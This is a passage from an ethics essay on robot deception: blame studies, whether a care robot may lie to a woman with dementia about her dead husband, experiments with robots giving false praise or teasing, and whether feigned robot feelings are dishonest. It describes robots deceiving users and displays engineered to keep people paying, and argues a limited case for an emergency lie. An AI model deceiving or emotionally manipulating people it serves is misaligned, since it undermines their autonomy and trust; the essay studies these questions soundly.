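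The difference in expectations has held up poorly in the United States. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed one of the 2015 experiments and found that 73.5% of people thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. That gap could easily be due to chance, and they mention unpublished replications in which it disappeared. The difference in blame has held up better. A series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans found it again on average, though it was small.

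Komatsu and colleagues then tested whether the finding holds in Japan, where 503 people read a translation of the story in the first experiment. They rated blame on a sliding scale from none to the most possible. Those who read that the agent let the four miners die gave the robot 30.4 and the human 22.0. When the agent diverted the train, the scores were close, with 36.3 for the robot and 38.3 for the human.

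The second experiment compared 712 Japanese students with 422 Americans and used a harsher dilemma, in which saving the miners meant dropping a worker down a chute to his death. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, with average ratings of 23.7 and 14.3. This pattern did not differ detectably between the countries, although the gap was not significant among the Americans alone. Views on whether the killing was permissible did differ by country. In Japan, 50.6% thought it permissible for a robot and 39.7% for a human, while Americans made almost no distinction (54.8% and 56.8%).

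People are not generally harsher on robots than on humans. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, found that people judged human and robot advisers alike, and preferred those who put the common good above one person's life. A robot's appearance also affects how people judge it. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, showed people pictures of the agent in the mining story. According to the summary in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone than for diverting it, but blamed a humanoid robot, like a human, more for diverting it.

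One proposed explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) attributes this conclusion to an earlier set of more than 80 randomised experiments. If it applied to lies, blame should drop more for a robot than for a human when the lie turns out to be true and misleads nobody. Kneer's participants did blame Ken less in that case, but the drop was about the same for the robot and the human. The 2022 paper offers a possible reason. It found that people judge a machine more as they would a human when they think it has more agency, and Kneer's robot had a lot of agency because it made its own decisions.

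The lie to Maria resembles the mining dilemma in that the robot must break one norm to keep another. If people want robots to choose whatever does the least harm, they might blame a robot more than a human carer for telling Maria that her husband is dead, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Whom people blame besides the robot

In the filming story, 111 of 161 readers named the property's owner or manager as another deceiver, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The story never says who arranged the recording, so these readers inferred this from who stood to gain. They were in effect asking Danaher's Cyrano question of whose purposes a robot's signals serve.

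In the other two stories, far fewer readers said that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. Many pointed out that the robot was only following its programming, but 62% of those who said this about the claim of soreness named no other deceiver. They may still have held the programmer responsible. Rosero and colleagues asked who else had engaged in deception, and someone can be responsible for a robot's words without seeming deceptive, particularly if the aim was to comfort a patient.

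If only people can answer for a robot's deceptions, it matters whether blaming the robot reduces the blame they receive. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or autonomous machine. In the third study, however, the more people blamed one of the two, the less they blamed the other. Kneer warns that people who use robots for deceptive marketing could benefit from this. But *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites studies in which people blamed the firm that deployed a service robot more than they blamed the robot for its mistakes. A firm whose name is known may find it harder to shift blame onto its robot than an anonymous programmer would.

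People also seem readier to apply a norm to a robot than to blame it for breaking one. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared a human, a company and a robot that did the same thing. People thought the act about equally wrong but blamed the robot somewhat less. Some participants in the study by Komatsu and colleagues refused to judge the robot at all, for instance because it was "just a robot". In the second experiment, they made up 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans who read about a robot, and the researchers left them out of the comparisons of blame. Participants raised such objections much more often when explaining how much blame the robot deserved (18%) than when explaining what it was permitted to do (under 5%).

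### What people expect and what is right

These findings do not settle how a robot ought to behave. The people who approved of the lie to Maria were onlookers, and their approval alone does not make it acceptable to lie to a person with dementia. Similarly, landlords in a survey might well support filming guests, but Alex would have just as much reason to complain.

People's expectations also change with the products they live with. If every robot housekeeper filmed the rooms it cleaned and everyone knew it, guests would expect to be filmed. The filming would then no longer be deceptive on Danaher's definition, because it would not violate anyone's expectations, but the robots would still be filming the guests. A manufacturer should not be able to make its robots honest simply by getting people used to being watched.

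Still, designers need to know what people expect, because whether a signal misleads depends on how people understand it. A company may believe it has said nothing about cameras, while its customers infer from the robot's job that it only cleans. The company can discover such misunderstandings before it sells the robot by asking people what they think the robot is doing when it closes its eyes or its light goes off.

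Designers also need to know whom people will blame. If the owner of a lying robot blames only the robot, its manufacturer has less reason to stop it from lying, so the robot should make it easy to see which company is responsible for what it says. Surveys can show where opinion is too divided for any default to suit everyone, as it was over the lie to Maria. A manufacturer should expect some families to object whether it builds such lies into a care robot or rules them out.

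## May a robot lie for the good of the person it serves?

Nora, a woman with dementia, asks where her husband John is, but John is dead. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) uses her case to show how a carer might reply. The report presents an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a UK charity, into truth and lying in dementia care. The carers in the report are human, but if Nora lived at home with a care robot, she might ask it when John will be back. The robot could tell her the truth, lie, change the subject or call a carer.

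### Four replies to Nora

The truth can be told kindly. In the inquiry's example, care home staff took Nora to her room, looked at photographs with her and told her stories about John's life, including the funeral she had attended. She grieved, but she also felt some relief and stopped searching for him. Telling her the truth respects her as an adult who can mourn her own husband, and Kirtley and Williamson think it can strengthen her trust in whoever tells it. But a robot that says "John died three years ago" and then leaves gives her the news without the comfort. She may also forget, ask again in ten minutes and grieve as if for the first time. The inquiry's panel, which included people with dementia, thought it wrong to keep reminding someone of a death when this distresses them.

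Telling Nora "He'll be home soon" will probably calm her fastest, but what happens next depends on how much she remembers. Kirtley and Williamson describe a carer who persuades someone to wash by inventing a friend who is coming to tea. The person may forget about the friend and have a good day, or may spend it angry and confused because nobody came. Nora could likewise sit up waiting for John. The lie also denies her the chance to mourn him or to make decisions knowing he is dead. Many people with dementia understand more at some times than at others, so she may one morning remember both that John is dead and that the robot told her he was coming.

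Nora loves flowers, so a carer might change the subject by offering to show her the new tulips. In the inquiry's version, the carer begins with "I'm not sure", despite knowing that John is dead. A robot could leave out this small lie. The tulips may soothe Nora, but she learns nothing about John and may notice that nobody has answered her. The panel saw distraction as a temporary measure because it doesn't address the cause of the distress. It preferred that the carer first ask her about John, for instance how they met. Her answer may reveal that she wants something a carer can provide, such as a hug or someone to talk to about the children.

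Finally, the robot could tell Nora that it will find someone to talk with her about John, and then call her daughter or a nurse. This deceives nobody and brings in a person who can judge how much she can bear. But it takes away some of Nora's control, since she asked the robot and may not want her daughter to know she asked. It also works only if somebody answers. At three in the morning the wait may upset her more than the truth would, and if the robot promises help that never comes, she will have reason to distrust it.

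It seems best for the robot to first ask Nora about John, then call someone if she stays upset. It is harder to decide whether the robot may lie to her if neither helps.

### The case for a kind lie

Isaac and Bridewell think a robot may lie for the good of the person it serves, because the goal of a lie is sometimes more important than honesty. If sparing Nora pain matters more than telling her the truth, the robot should spare her pain. Danaher illustrates the general point with the example of people who hid Jews in their basements and lied about it to the Nazi authorities, and who are now admired by almost everyone.

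The example shows that honesty can be overridden, but it is very different from Nora's case. Those people lied to a persecutor to save someone else's life, whereas the robot would be lying to the person it serves, about her own husband. Danaher also reports that Isaac and Bridewell count the smooth integration of robots into society among the goods that can justify a lie. This is a much weaker excuse than sparing Nora pain, because a robot's maker gains sales when the robot gets along with everybody.

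Matthias, in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), starts from a different kind of deception. Many users know little about robotics, and an older person who talks with a robot may credit it with abilities it lacks, so that one could accuse the manufacturer of deceiving her. Matthias examines how this affects trust and her autonomy, and formulates four criteria that a robot's deception must meet to be permissible. He adds that deception which meets them is in some cases "morally indicated". This is stronger than permission, because it implies that a carer who tells Nora the truth in such a case makes a mistake.

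The roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin want social robots to deceive people only when it benefits the person deceived, which they call other-oriented deception. They point out that people already do this. Doctors give placebos, rescuers play down a victim's injuries, and a German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, where residents who wander off to catch a bus home can wait safely.

Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, also tested whether a robot's deception can help. They asked 34 people aged 58 to 95 to sort pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. For each question, a recorded voice read a list of letters, stopped without warning and asked for the third letter from the end. A small humanoid robot then made a happy gesture for a right answer and a sad one for a wrong answer. In a second round, a screen that turned green or red replaced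 the robot. Half the participants always got true feedback. For the other half, the robot began celebrating wrong answers once someone had made more than two mistakes, which came to about two false celebrations per person.

The people whom the robot deceived reported less frustration, less time pressure and less effort, but they did not do better. They answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in frustration, one of six scales, was only just significant (p = 0.044). Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived participants were more engaged in the task. But people who hear that they are doing well might simply try less hard, which would be a poor result in rehabilitation. The false praise was also for a memory test, and it would not have been kind if the robot had been praising someone for putting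 a pill in the wrong box.

The participants were undecided. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.24 to the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans, and 3.0 to the statement that a robot should always be honest. They accepted deception slightly more when Shim and Arkin named a specific context for it.

### A trick that people enjoyed

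Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and whisk it away as the customer reaches for it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with a fake cone on a 55 cm rod. It has five tricks, such as bouncing the cone from side to side or swinging it away in a large arc at the last moment. The team analysed data from 90 people, who had not been told to expect tricks. Each person experienced both a plain handover and a teasing one, in random order, and filled in questionnaires after each.

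The scores below are effect sizes (partial eta squared). Each is the share of variation in a rating that is associated with the type of handover, after excluding variation the analysis attributes to other sources. Kim and colleagues treat 0.06 as a medium effect and 0.14 as a large one.

| Rating | Higher for | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | Teasing | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Teasing | 0.45 |
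| Engagement | Teasing | 0.42 |
| Challenge | Teasing | 0.56 |
| Robot's competence | Teasing | 0.06 |
| Participant's own competence | Plain | 0.62 |
| Robot's reliability | Plain | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Plain | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Plain | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Plain | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Plain | 0.50 |

So people liked the trick but trusted the robot less because of it. Kim and colleagues also varied how long the teasing lasted. The longest version took four times as long as the shortest, but none of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. People who managed to grab the cone felt no safer than those who failed. Only the group with the longest teasing would have paid more for ice cream from the teasing robot ($9.87, compared with $4.59 for the plain handover), and the answers varied widely.

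Some of the lost trust may have little to do with dishonesty. A rod swinging past your hand is alarming, and a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is less reliable at handing it over. But participants also rated the teasing robot as less ethical and less benevolent, even though the trick was harmless and they could see it happen. A lie about John would be hidden from Nora, and she would not enjoy discovering it. However, the experiment covered one short laboratory session, so it did not test how months of harmless tricks would affect trust at home.

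### Autonomy, error and scale

Someone who tells a kind lie decides what another person may know about her own life. This is usually reason enough not to lie to an adult who can make her own decisions. Kirtley and Williamson hold that if a person with dementia has the mental capacity to decide whether to shower, carers must respect her choice and may use only the truth to try to change her mind.

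The same reasoning counts against most white lies to healthy owners. Suppose an owner asks her robot whether the guests disliked her fish pie, and the robot heard them complain. Saying "no" would spare her feelings, but she can cope with the truth and may want it before she cooks the pie again. If she would rather not know, she can tell the robot so in advance. If the robot ought to protect the guests' privacy, it can decline to repeat what they said.

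Nora may lack the capacity to take in John's death. Those who would let the robot lie can also argue that a lie may respect her autonomy if she agreed to it earlier. Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking people, while they can still answer, how truthful they would want others to be with them later. Nora might have said that if she ever kept asking for John, she would like to be told that he was on his way. This seems the best defence of a therapeutic lie, but it is not conclusive. The inquiry heard of many people whose opinions changed substantially in later years, and a ticked box when the family sets up the robot would be poor evidence of what Nora wanted.

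People who lie for someone's good can also be wrong about what is good for that person. The inquiry heard about a care home resident who refused to get up most mornings and heard the voices of "gangsters". Staff wanted her detained under mental health law. Her family then explained that years earlier, young drug dealers from the flat above had burned her out of her house. The staff had been gathering outside her door to discuss how to handle her, and to her they resembled the gang. Once they went in one at a time and sat with her first, the voices diminished and she came off her medication. If a robot had told her the gangsters had gone, it might have calmed her for a morning, but nobody would have found the cause.

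A robot could make up for some of this by keeping better records than busy staff do. It could note every reply it gave Nora and how she reacted, to learn what works for her. But its designers would have to decide what "works" means. Calm is easy to measure, and a robot that learned only from how calm she was would probably learn to lie. Kirtley and Williamson distinguish wellbeing from happiness and include sadness and doubt in wellbeing, so an afternoon of grief might be good for Nora even if the robot recorded it as a failure.

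Scale also matters, because a carer who lies to Nora makes one decision about one woman, whereas a manufacturer sets a policy for every home with its robot. If 10,000 robots each hear such a question five times a day, and the lie is the wrong reply one time in 100, they will tell 500 harmful lies a day, all from the same mistake. The inquiry's panel objected to fake environments in care homes for a similar reason: a lounge made to look like a 1950s English pub may mean nothing to a resident who immigrated later.

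The policy would also affect people without dementia. Once they know that a robot lies to some users for their own good, they may wonder whether it is lying to them too when it says the back door is locked. Arkin himself warns in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* that if nobody sets limits, people may one day be unable to trust their own intelligent devices.

But a ban on lying is also a single policy. If the manufacturer forbids lies without giving its robots anything better to say, they will break the news of a death to thousands of widows, over and over. Outsiders can, however, inspect a common policy, and the manufacturer can correct it in every home at once. Carers' lies are harder to examine. The inquiry found that carers often don't record them for fear of criticism, so colleagues cannot learn from the ones that go wrong. The argument from scale therefore supports testing, outside inspection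 and adjustment to the individual more than it supports a ban.

### What robots in dementia care have done so far

No experiment has yet settled whether people with dementia do better with a robot that lies. The closest thing to an overview is *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without estimating one overall effect. To find out which features of a robot mislead people about its nature, the team searched six databases, screened 688 papers and kept 26 studies with a total of 558 people with dementia. Most of the robots resembled animals, and only six of the 21 models could speak in words, so the review provides little evidence about spoken lies.

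Participants often treated the robots as alive. Some worried that a robot cat was hungry or injured, though whether the robot's lifelike behaviour is dishonest is a separate question. Their beliefs also shifted, with one participant recognising a robot cat as a machine on some days and taking it for a real cat on others. Wang and colleagues warn that affection alone does not show that anyone is deceived, because people without dementia also talk to robots they know to be machines. They propose calling it deception when a quick first impression produces a false belief that slower reasoning does not correct. They could not tell from the evidence so far which features lead to it.

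People, too, helped create the false impressions. Thirteen studies reported how staff, relatives or researchers talked about the robot while someone was using it. In eight, they explained truthfully, or at least neutrally, what it was, but in five they kept up the illusion that it was alive. One staff member told a patient that Paro, a robot seal that cannot speak, seemed to like him.

The gaps in the research are large:

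- Only seven of the 26 studies described how people first met the robot. Four introduced it as a robot, two left its nature open, and in one the staff treated it like a human baby.
- None reported a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards what the robot was.
- Most accounts of what participants thought came from researchers and carers, not from the participants.
- Just 14 studies reported how severe the dementia was. Of the 164 people in the review's count by severity, 22 had severe dementia.

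The benefits are uncertain as well. Many studies described better moods or less loneliness, but only nine measured changes quantitatively, and few of those changes were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues would allow deception if its therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, and they ask who should make that decision. The evidence is too weak for anyone to make it well, especially for people with severe dementia, who are the most likely to hold beliefs that others do not share.

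### Should a robot have a carer's latitude?

Human carers are sometimes allowed to lie. The inquiry's panel listed their possible responses in order: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting her, going along with her belief, and lying. Carers should start as close to the whole truth as they can and move down the list only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. They may lie only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm.

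The panel used "lie" more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean a blatant untruth that the carer initiates. If Nora says that John must be working late and the carer agrees, the panel would probably call this going along with her, although it fits the standard definition of a lie. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots, advising carers to go along with a person's mistaken belief if necessary but not to encourage it.

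Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for Mum* suggests that stepping into the person's reality for a while is sometimes the kindest thing to do. Abdool's framework for caregivers deciding whether to deceive a patient requires a significant chance of benefit and no better alternative, and also considers the patient's mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric truth telling* describes a flowchart for clinicians that ends with two checks: whether the clinician would be prepared to defend the deception at a formal hearing, and whether the patient, or a reasonable person, would probably have agreed to it in advance. In practice, carers seem to lie more freely than any of this guidance allows. A researcher on the inquiry's panel said that 98% of professional carers admit to regularly telling untruths.

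A robot should have less freedom to lie than a human carer, partly because it cannot defend itself at a hearing, so somebody else has to answer for its lies. The guidance in *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?* accepts deception that benefits the person deceived, in elder care for example, but only if the designer justifies it and an external authority certifies the reasons. Affective systems are machines that deal with emotions, such as companion robots.

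Carers also feel guilty about lying, and the panel noted that their discomfort grows as they move towards outright lies. Guilt is hard on them, but it probably makes them hesitate. A robot has no similar restraint unless someone builds one in. It also seldom has a carer's best excuse, lack of time. A nurse with nine other residents to dress may say "He'll be home soon" because she has to leave. The robot can spend an hour asking Nora about John, and do the same tomorrow.

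It therefore seems reasonable to build care robots that do not introduce lies of their own in ordinary conversation. Nora's family and carers could agree in advance that the robot may go along with her belief if this helps her, following her earlier wishes as far as they know them. The robot should record what it tells her, so that they can check whether it helps and keep their own replies consistent with it. It should never deceive them about what it has said, and it should never tell Nora a lie that serves its maker's interests.

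In an emergency, though, a lie may be justified. Suppose it is a freezing night, and Nora has put on her coat to look for John. The robot should call for help, ask her about him and invite her to wait indoors. If she still tries to leave before help arrives, saying "He's on his way, let's wait here" could save her life. A human carer could justifiably say this, and so could the robot, provided it tells whoever arrives what it said.

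## Is it dishonest for a robot to show feelings it does not have?

A care robot that never lies to Nora about her husband might still sigh when she cries, or tell her in the morning that it missed her. Such displays can comfort people. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware* credits LOVOT, an emotionally responsive robot, with bringing joy to people in elder care, but also raises the possibility that it could slowly replace human company. If nothing in the robot corresponds to the sigh, the sigh fits Danaher's category of superficial state deception, although he thinks it usually deceives nobody. His critics think feigned affection is one of the worst things a care robot can offer.

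### Real affection and the belief in it

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In The Hands Of Machines* that robots cannot care for anyone. Caring includes taking someone's hand or crying with her, and they think these responses make sense only from a creature that shares human frailties. They conclude that an older woman who feels that her robot cares for her is almost always deluded about what it offers.

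Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons why it is bad to be deluded about a robot's feelings. People have a duty to see the world as it is, and neglecting it is a minor moral failure. More importantly, most people want real love and real friends, not just the belief that they have them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a better life. Sparrow and Sparrow think most people would refuse to give up their own lives for it, even though they might be happier inside. By the same reasoning, feigned love can make someone happier without making them better off. It may even leave them worse off, since people who believe they already have a friend may stop looking for one. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, likewise puts the objective elements of welfare above happiness.

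The duty to see the world as it is seems a weak reason in Nora's case, because dementia limits how far she can fulfil it. The argument about what people want is much stronger, but it applies only if their pleasure in the robot depends on a false belief. Sparrow and Sparrow concede in a footnote that someone could enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. They also thought no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, which looks dated now that people form lasting attachments to chatbots.

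Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and older people respond to robots, objects to the feigned feeling itself. She allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love" (quoted by Danaher). The contrast is plausible, because a correct sum is just as useful whoever works it out, while affection matters to people largely because someone feels it. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) summarise her charge as "cheating", in that social robots trigger people's nurturing instincts and convince them of a reciprocal bond that the robots cannot provide. Turkle also fears that children who grow up with undemanding companions may not learn empathy.

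Sharkey and Sharkey rest their case on the harm that false beliefs cause, whatever the maker intended. They expect several kinds:

- Children may come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them, and miss the give and take of friendship.
- Relatives may visit an older person less because the robot seems to meet her need for company.
- People may confide in a robot they think of as a friend, and its maker may use what it learns to sell them things.
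- Parents or care homes may trust a robot that seems to understand people with decisions it cannot make, such as whether a child with scissors is doing a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster.

They admit that the risks to children are speculative, because nobody could ethically raise children with robots to find out. Instead they cite Romanian orphans and Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys left alone with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. Those cases show what happens when the young have no real carer, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a robot that sighs in a house full of people.

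Sorell and Draper, to whom the Sharkeys respond, would call a robot deceptive only if its design misled people into taking it for a real human or animal. This definition is too narrow, because a woman may know that Paro, the robotic seal, is a machine and still believe that it is fond of her.

### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Danaher replies with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. He does not claim that feelings are nothing more than behaviour. His claim is about evidence, and it runs as follows:

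1. Nobody can observe another's feelings directly. His partner cannot look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does.
2. Outward behaviour is therefore the best evidence that anyone has of another's inner states.
3. Other evidence, such as whether something has a brain or living tissue, does not override behaviour that is complete and consistent.
4. So if a robot behaves completely and consistently as if it cared, people are justified in treating its care as genuine. Its displays are not deceptive merely because they come from a robot.

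Completeness means that the rest of the robot's behaviour supports the signal. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but a gaze that followed people round the room and an ability to describe their clothes would. Consistency means that the robot does not act against what it signals. On Danaher's view, a companion that professes affection and then works against its owner's interests is a false friend because of how it behaves, not because it lacks an inner feeling.

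The first two steps hold well enough between people. But behaviour is good evidence of a feeling only when the feeling explains it better than the alternatives do. His partner knows that he is the same kind of creature as she is, and she has no better explanation for his tenderness. If she found out that he was rehearsing for a play, she would learn much less about his feelings from the same words.

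Danaher supports the third step by pointing to people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else. Nobody thinks their feelings are fake. He then asks readers to imagine someone who behaved normally with no brain tissue at all, and doubts that they would dismiss that person's feelings either. This is a good argument against judging a robot by what it is made of, but it does not address what the robot's maker knows.

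Suppose an engineer programs a vacuum to play a recorded whimper whenever its wheels jam for ten seconds. She knows that the marketing department chose the sound and that the vacuum would play it whether or not anything inside it resembled fear. This gives us reason to doubt that the whimper expresses fear, without any appeal to brains or biology. Danaher could answer that a neuroscientist can also explain a human whimper mechanically. But the neuroscientist's explanation would include fear, as a state that also makes the person pull away and avoid the place later, while the engineer's explanation includes no such state. Danaher's answer would be more convincing if the vacuum monitored damage to itself, dropped other tasks to escape and later avoided the place where it had jammed.

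A robot that runs on a language model can produce rich and consistent talk of feelings whether or not it has any, because its training text is full of people describing love and fear. Completeness and consistency are hard to achieve with a script but fairly easy with such a model, at least in conversation, so they are weaker evidence that the robot has feelings. Its denials are weak evidence too, since the maker can train it to deny having feelings.

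Danaher adds that when people are unsure whom they owe duties to, they should err on the side of including too many. That is a reason not to mistreat a robot that might feel something, but it does not justify the robot's maker in telling Nora that the robot loves her, since she is the one who would be harmed if the claim is false.

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Danaher's argument concerns what an observer may reasonably believe about the robot, but the victim of a skilful fraud often has excellent reasons for her false belief. An owner could be justified in thinking that her robot cares, while the company that wrote its lines knows that it does not. Ethical behaviourism is thus better at showing that the owner isn't foolish than at clearing the company of dishonesty. A display of feeling seems dishonest when its maker has good reason to think that nothing in the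 robot corresponds to it, can foresee that users will believe otherwise, and profits from that belief, even if the maker did not set out to deceive anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey cite Matthias's view that a machine which says "I love you" involves deception that its designers can foresee without intending.

Sætra objects that Danaher separates feigned states from hidden ones too sharply, because a robot that feigns one thing usually hides another. For example, a robot that strokes its chin before answering pretends to ponder and hides that it could have replied at once.

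### Emotion as coordination or as theatre

Damiano and Dumouchel question whether anyone who responds to a robot's emotional expressions must hold a false belief about its mind. In their view, such expressions mainly help people coordinate what they do. People react to a face or a tone of voice without first working out what the other person feels, and they can react to a robot the same way. For example, if a kitchen robot droops its head because it cannot reach a cup, its owner may push the cup closer without thinking that the robot is sad. As Danaher explains their position, whether such a cue is true or false depends on its practical value in the relationship.

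Some research supports Damiano and Dumouchel's psychological account. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that people treat objects as human because of how they interact with them, regardless of what they believe about the objects. Adults do this even with things they know have no mental life. Damiano and Dumouchel also cite studies in which users of all ages placed robots somewhere between alive and not alive. Such users may have no definite false belief to correct. But someone who thinks her robot "sort of" loves her could still turn down an invitation in order to keep it company.

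Practical value is a poor test of honesty, however, unless it is clear who benefits. Suppose a companion robot sighs whenever its owner puts on her coat, and she responds by taking it off and staying in. The sigh may coordinate their behavior, but if it keeps her talking to a robot that she pays for by the month, its practical value is mainly to the company. And although people can respond to emotional cues without false beliefs, they may still have them.

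Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, asks whether we can describe these displays without the word "deception". He compares them to stage magic. The designer is like a magician, and the user helps to create the performance, so both bear some responsibility for it. Designers are responsible for the role and story they give a robot, and should look out for illusions they did not plan, such as the attachments people form to robot vacuums. He draws on the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who thought interface designers could learn from magicians but had to be honest about their tricks.

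The comparison suits a person who knows she is watching a show. Sharkey and Sharkey accept it for audiences with a reasonable knowledge of robotics, but much less readily for young children or older people with cognitive limitations. Nora cannot agree to be a co-performer in an act she does not recognise. A magic show also ends, whereas a companion robot performs every day in its owner's home. A magician is paid for the trick itself, but a robot's maker may earn more from what the trick leads people to do. Coeckelbergh recognises that some people have more power than others to deceive. His approach still allows the charge of deception, which *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* applies to a robot that seems able to converse as people do but cannot.

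### Could feigned feelings damage trust among people?

Sætra thinks robots' displays of feeling may harm even people who never own a robot, by making everyone less trusting. He suggests this could happen within a generation, as people who trust robots and are let down learn to be more cautious, and he expects their caution to extend to other people. It could also happen much more slowly. If robots exploit people's sensitivity to social cues, less sensitive people will be harder to exploit, so culture and evolution may come to favour them. He thinks this slower change could happen even if nobody noticed the deception.

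It is uncertain whether the caution would spread from robots to people. Someone who discovers that her robot's sigh is a recording may trust all sighs less, or only those of robots. People watch actors weep all their lives and still comfort friends who cry. Sætra himself cites research in which well-meant deception increased trust and cooperation in certain games. The evolutionary mechanism would require trusting people to be at a real disadvantage for many generations, and household robots seem unlikely to cause that.

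Sætra calls for research on how trust in robots affects trust between people. In one useful experiment, some households would live for a year with a robot that displays feelings, and others with the same robot without the displays. Before and after, researchers could test how much people trust strangers with money and how readily they believe a relative who looks upset. Partway through, they could also tell half of the households whose robots display feelings how the displays work. If trust in people fell mainly in the households that were told, that would support the learning mechanism. If people lost trust only in robots, Sætra's claim that the damage spreads to trust between people would look doubtful. Cultural change would be harder to detect, since researchers would have to follow communities that adopted robots at different rates, probably for decades.

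### Four levels of pretence

Designers who give a robot human warmth need to know how much pretence this involves. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a preliminary workshop paper by Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), sorts machines by how they present themselves. The levels rise from human likeness to agency (acting independently towards goals) to selfhood (a lasting identity with emotions of its own). At every level, the paper requires the informed consent of the user or a guardian, preferably through a conversation about the risks.

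| Level | What the robot claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human-like | A round robot vacuum that does not speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Human likeness, but it points out that it is a machine | An assistant that says "Remember, I am just a robot" before it gives advice | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | Human likeness and agency, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as learning or health |
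| 3: explicit | Human likeness, agency and selfhood | A robot that tells a chemotherapy patient it will be very upset if she skips her medication | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

The levels make designers notice claims they might otherwise add without thinking. A vacuum at level 0 moves to level 3 if it says "I love to vacuum!", and Babel and colleagues would lower it to level 1 if it added that it was joking and that robots cannot love things. They also point out that if a reading robot at level 2 tells a child how much it learns from her, someone has to decide when and how to tell her the truth, as with Santa Claus.

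But a higher-level deception is not always more harmful. Few adults would believe that a vacuum loves its work, whereas a lonely person might take the coach's encouragement to heart. The coach is also hard to place, because it says "I believe in you" and level 3 includes claims to have beliefs. Even at level 0, people may form false beliefs about a robot. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* uses the term "emergent anthropomorphism" for cases where people see human traits in a robot that nobody designed to be human-like. So after finding the right level, a designer should still ask what users will believe and who profits if they believe it.

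### Can a display mislead someone who knows better?

Sætra distinguishes full deception, in which someone mistakes a robot for a person or an animal, from partial deception, in which the person knows it is a robot but cannot help reacting as if it were alive. He compares partial deception to the effect of a poster of a pair of eyes, which can make people behave better. Sparrow and Sparrow also count unconscious reactions among the delusions that make people feel cared for. But someone who cries at a film does not believe the actor has died, and it seems odd to say that a robot has deceived its owner if she has no false belief.

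People can know that something is a robot and still hold false beliefs about it, though. An owner may think that her robot prefers her to her sister. She may accept that robots feel nothing but forget it when hers begs her to stay. Babel and colleagues cite Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs about chatbots lead people to apply the wrong social norms, and that this can persist even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. An owner may also understand that her robot's sighs express no feeling but take them for harmless decoration, when the company added them to sell subscriptions.

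A display of feeling can also influence people without deceiving them. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, the humanoid robot NAO tried to sway people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. The participants may not have believed that NAO could be happy. If so, they could accuse its designers of manipulating them, but not of deceiving them about its feelings.

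The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has suggested a law that would make robots continually remind users that they are machines without emotions, which might correct false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders would stop people becoming attached, and think the reminders might spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives. They have not tested this, but some older adults in the field study mentioned earlier were attached to robots they found emotionally deceptive. Babel and colleagues think the value of reminders depends on the robot's job. An assistant that keeps someone's diary works just as well if it admits that it is a machine, but a tutor or companion may become less effective.

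How much a reminder helps also depends on its content and timing. Most owners already know that the robot is a robot. An owner would benefit more from hearing, before she renews a subscription, that the company wrote the robot's pleas for her to stay. Constant corrections also create a problem for a robot that professes love all day, because by Danaher's standard of consistency, each denial makes the affection harder to defend as genuine. It is usually better for the robot not to claim the feeling in the first place. The vacuum can still whimper to signal that it needs help, provided that it says "I'm stuck" and not "I'm frightened".

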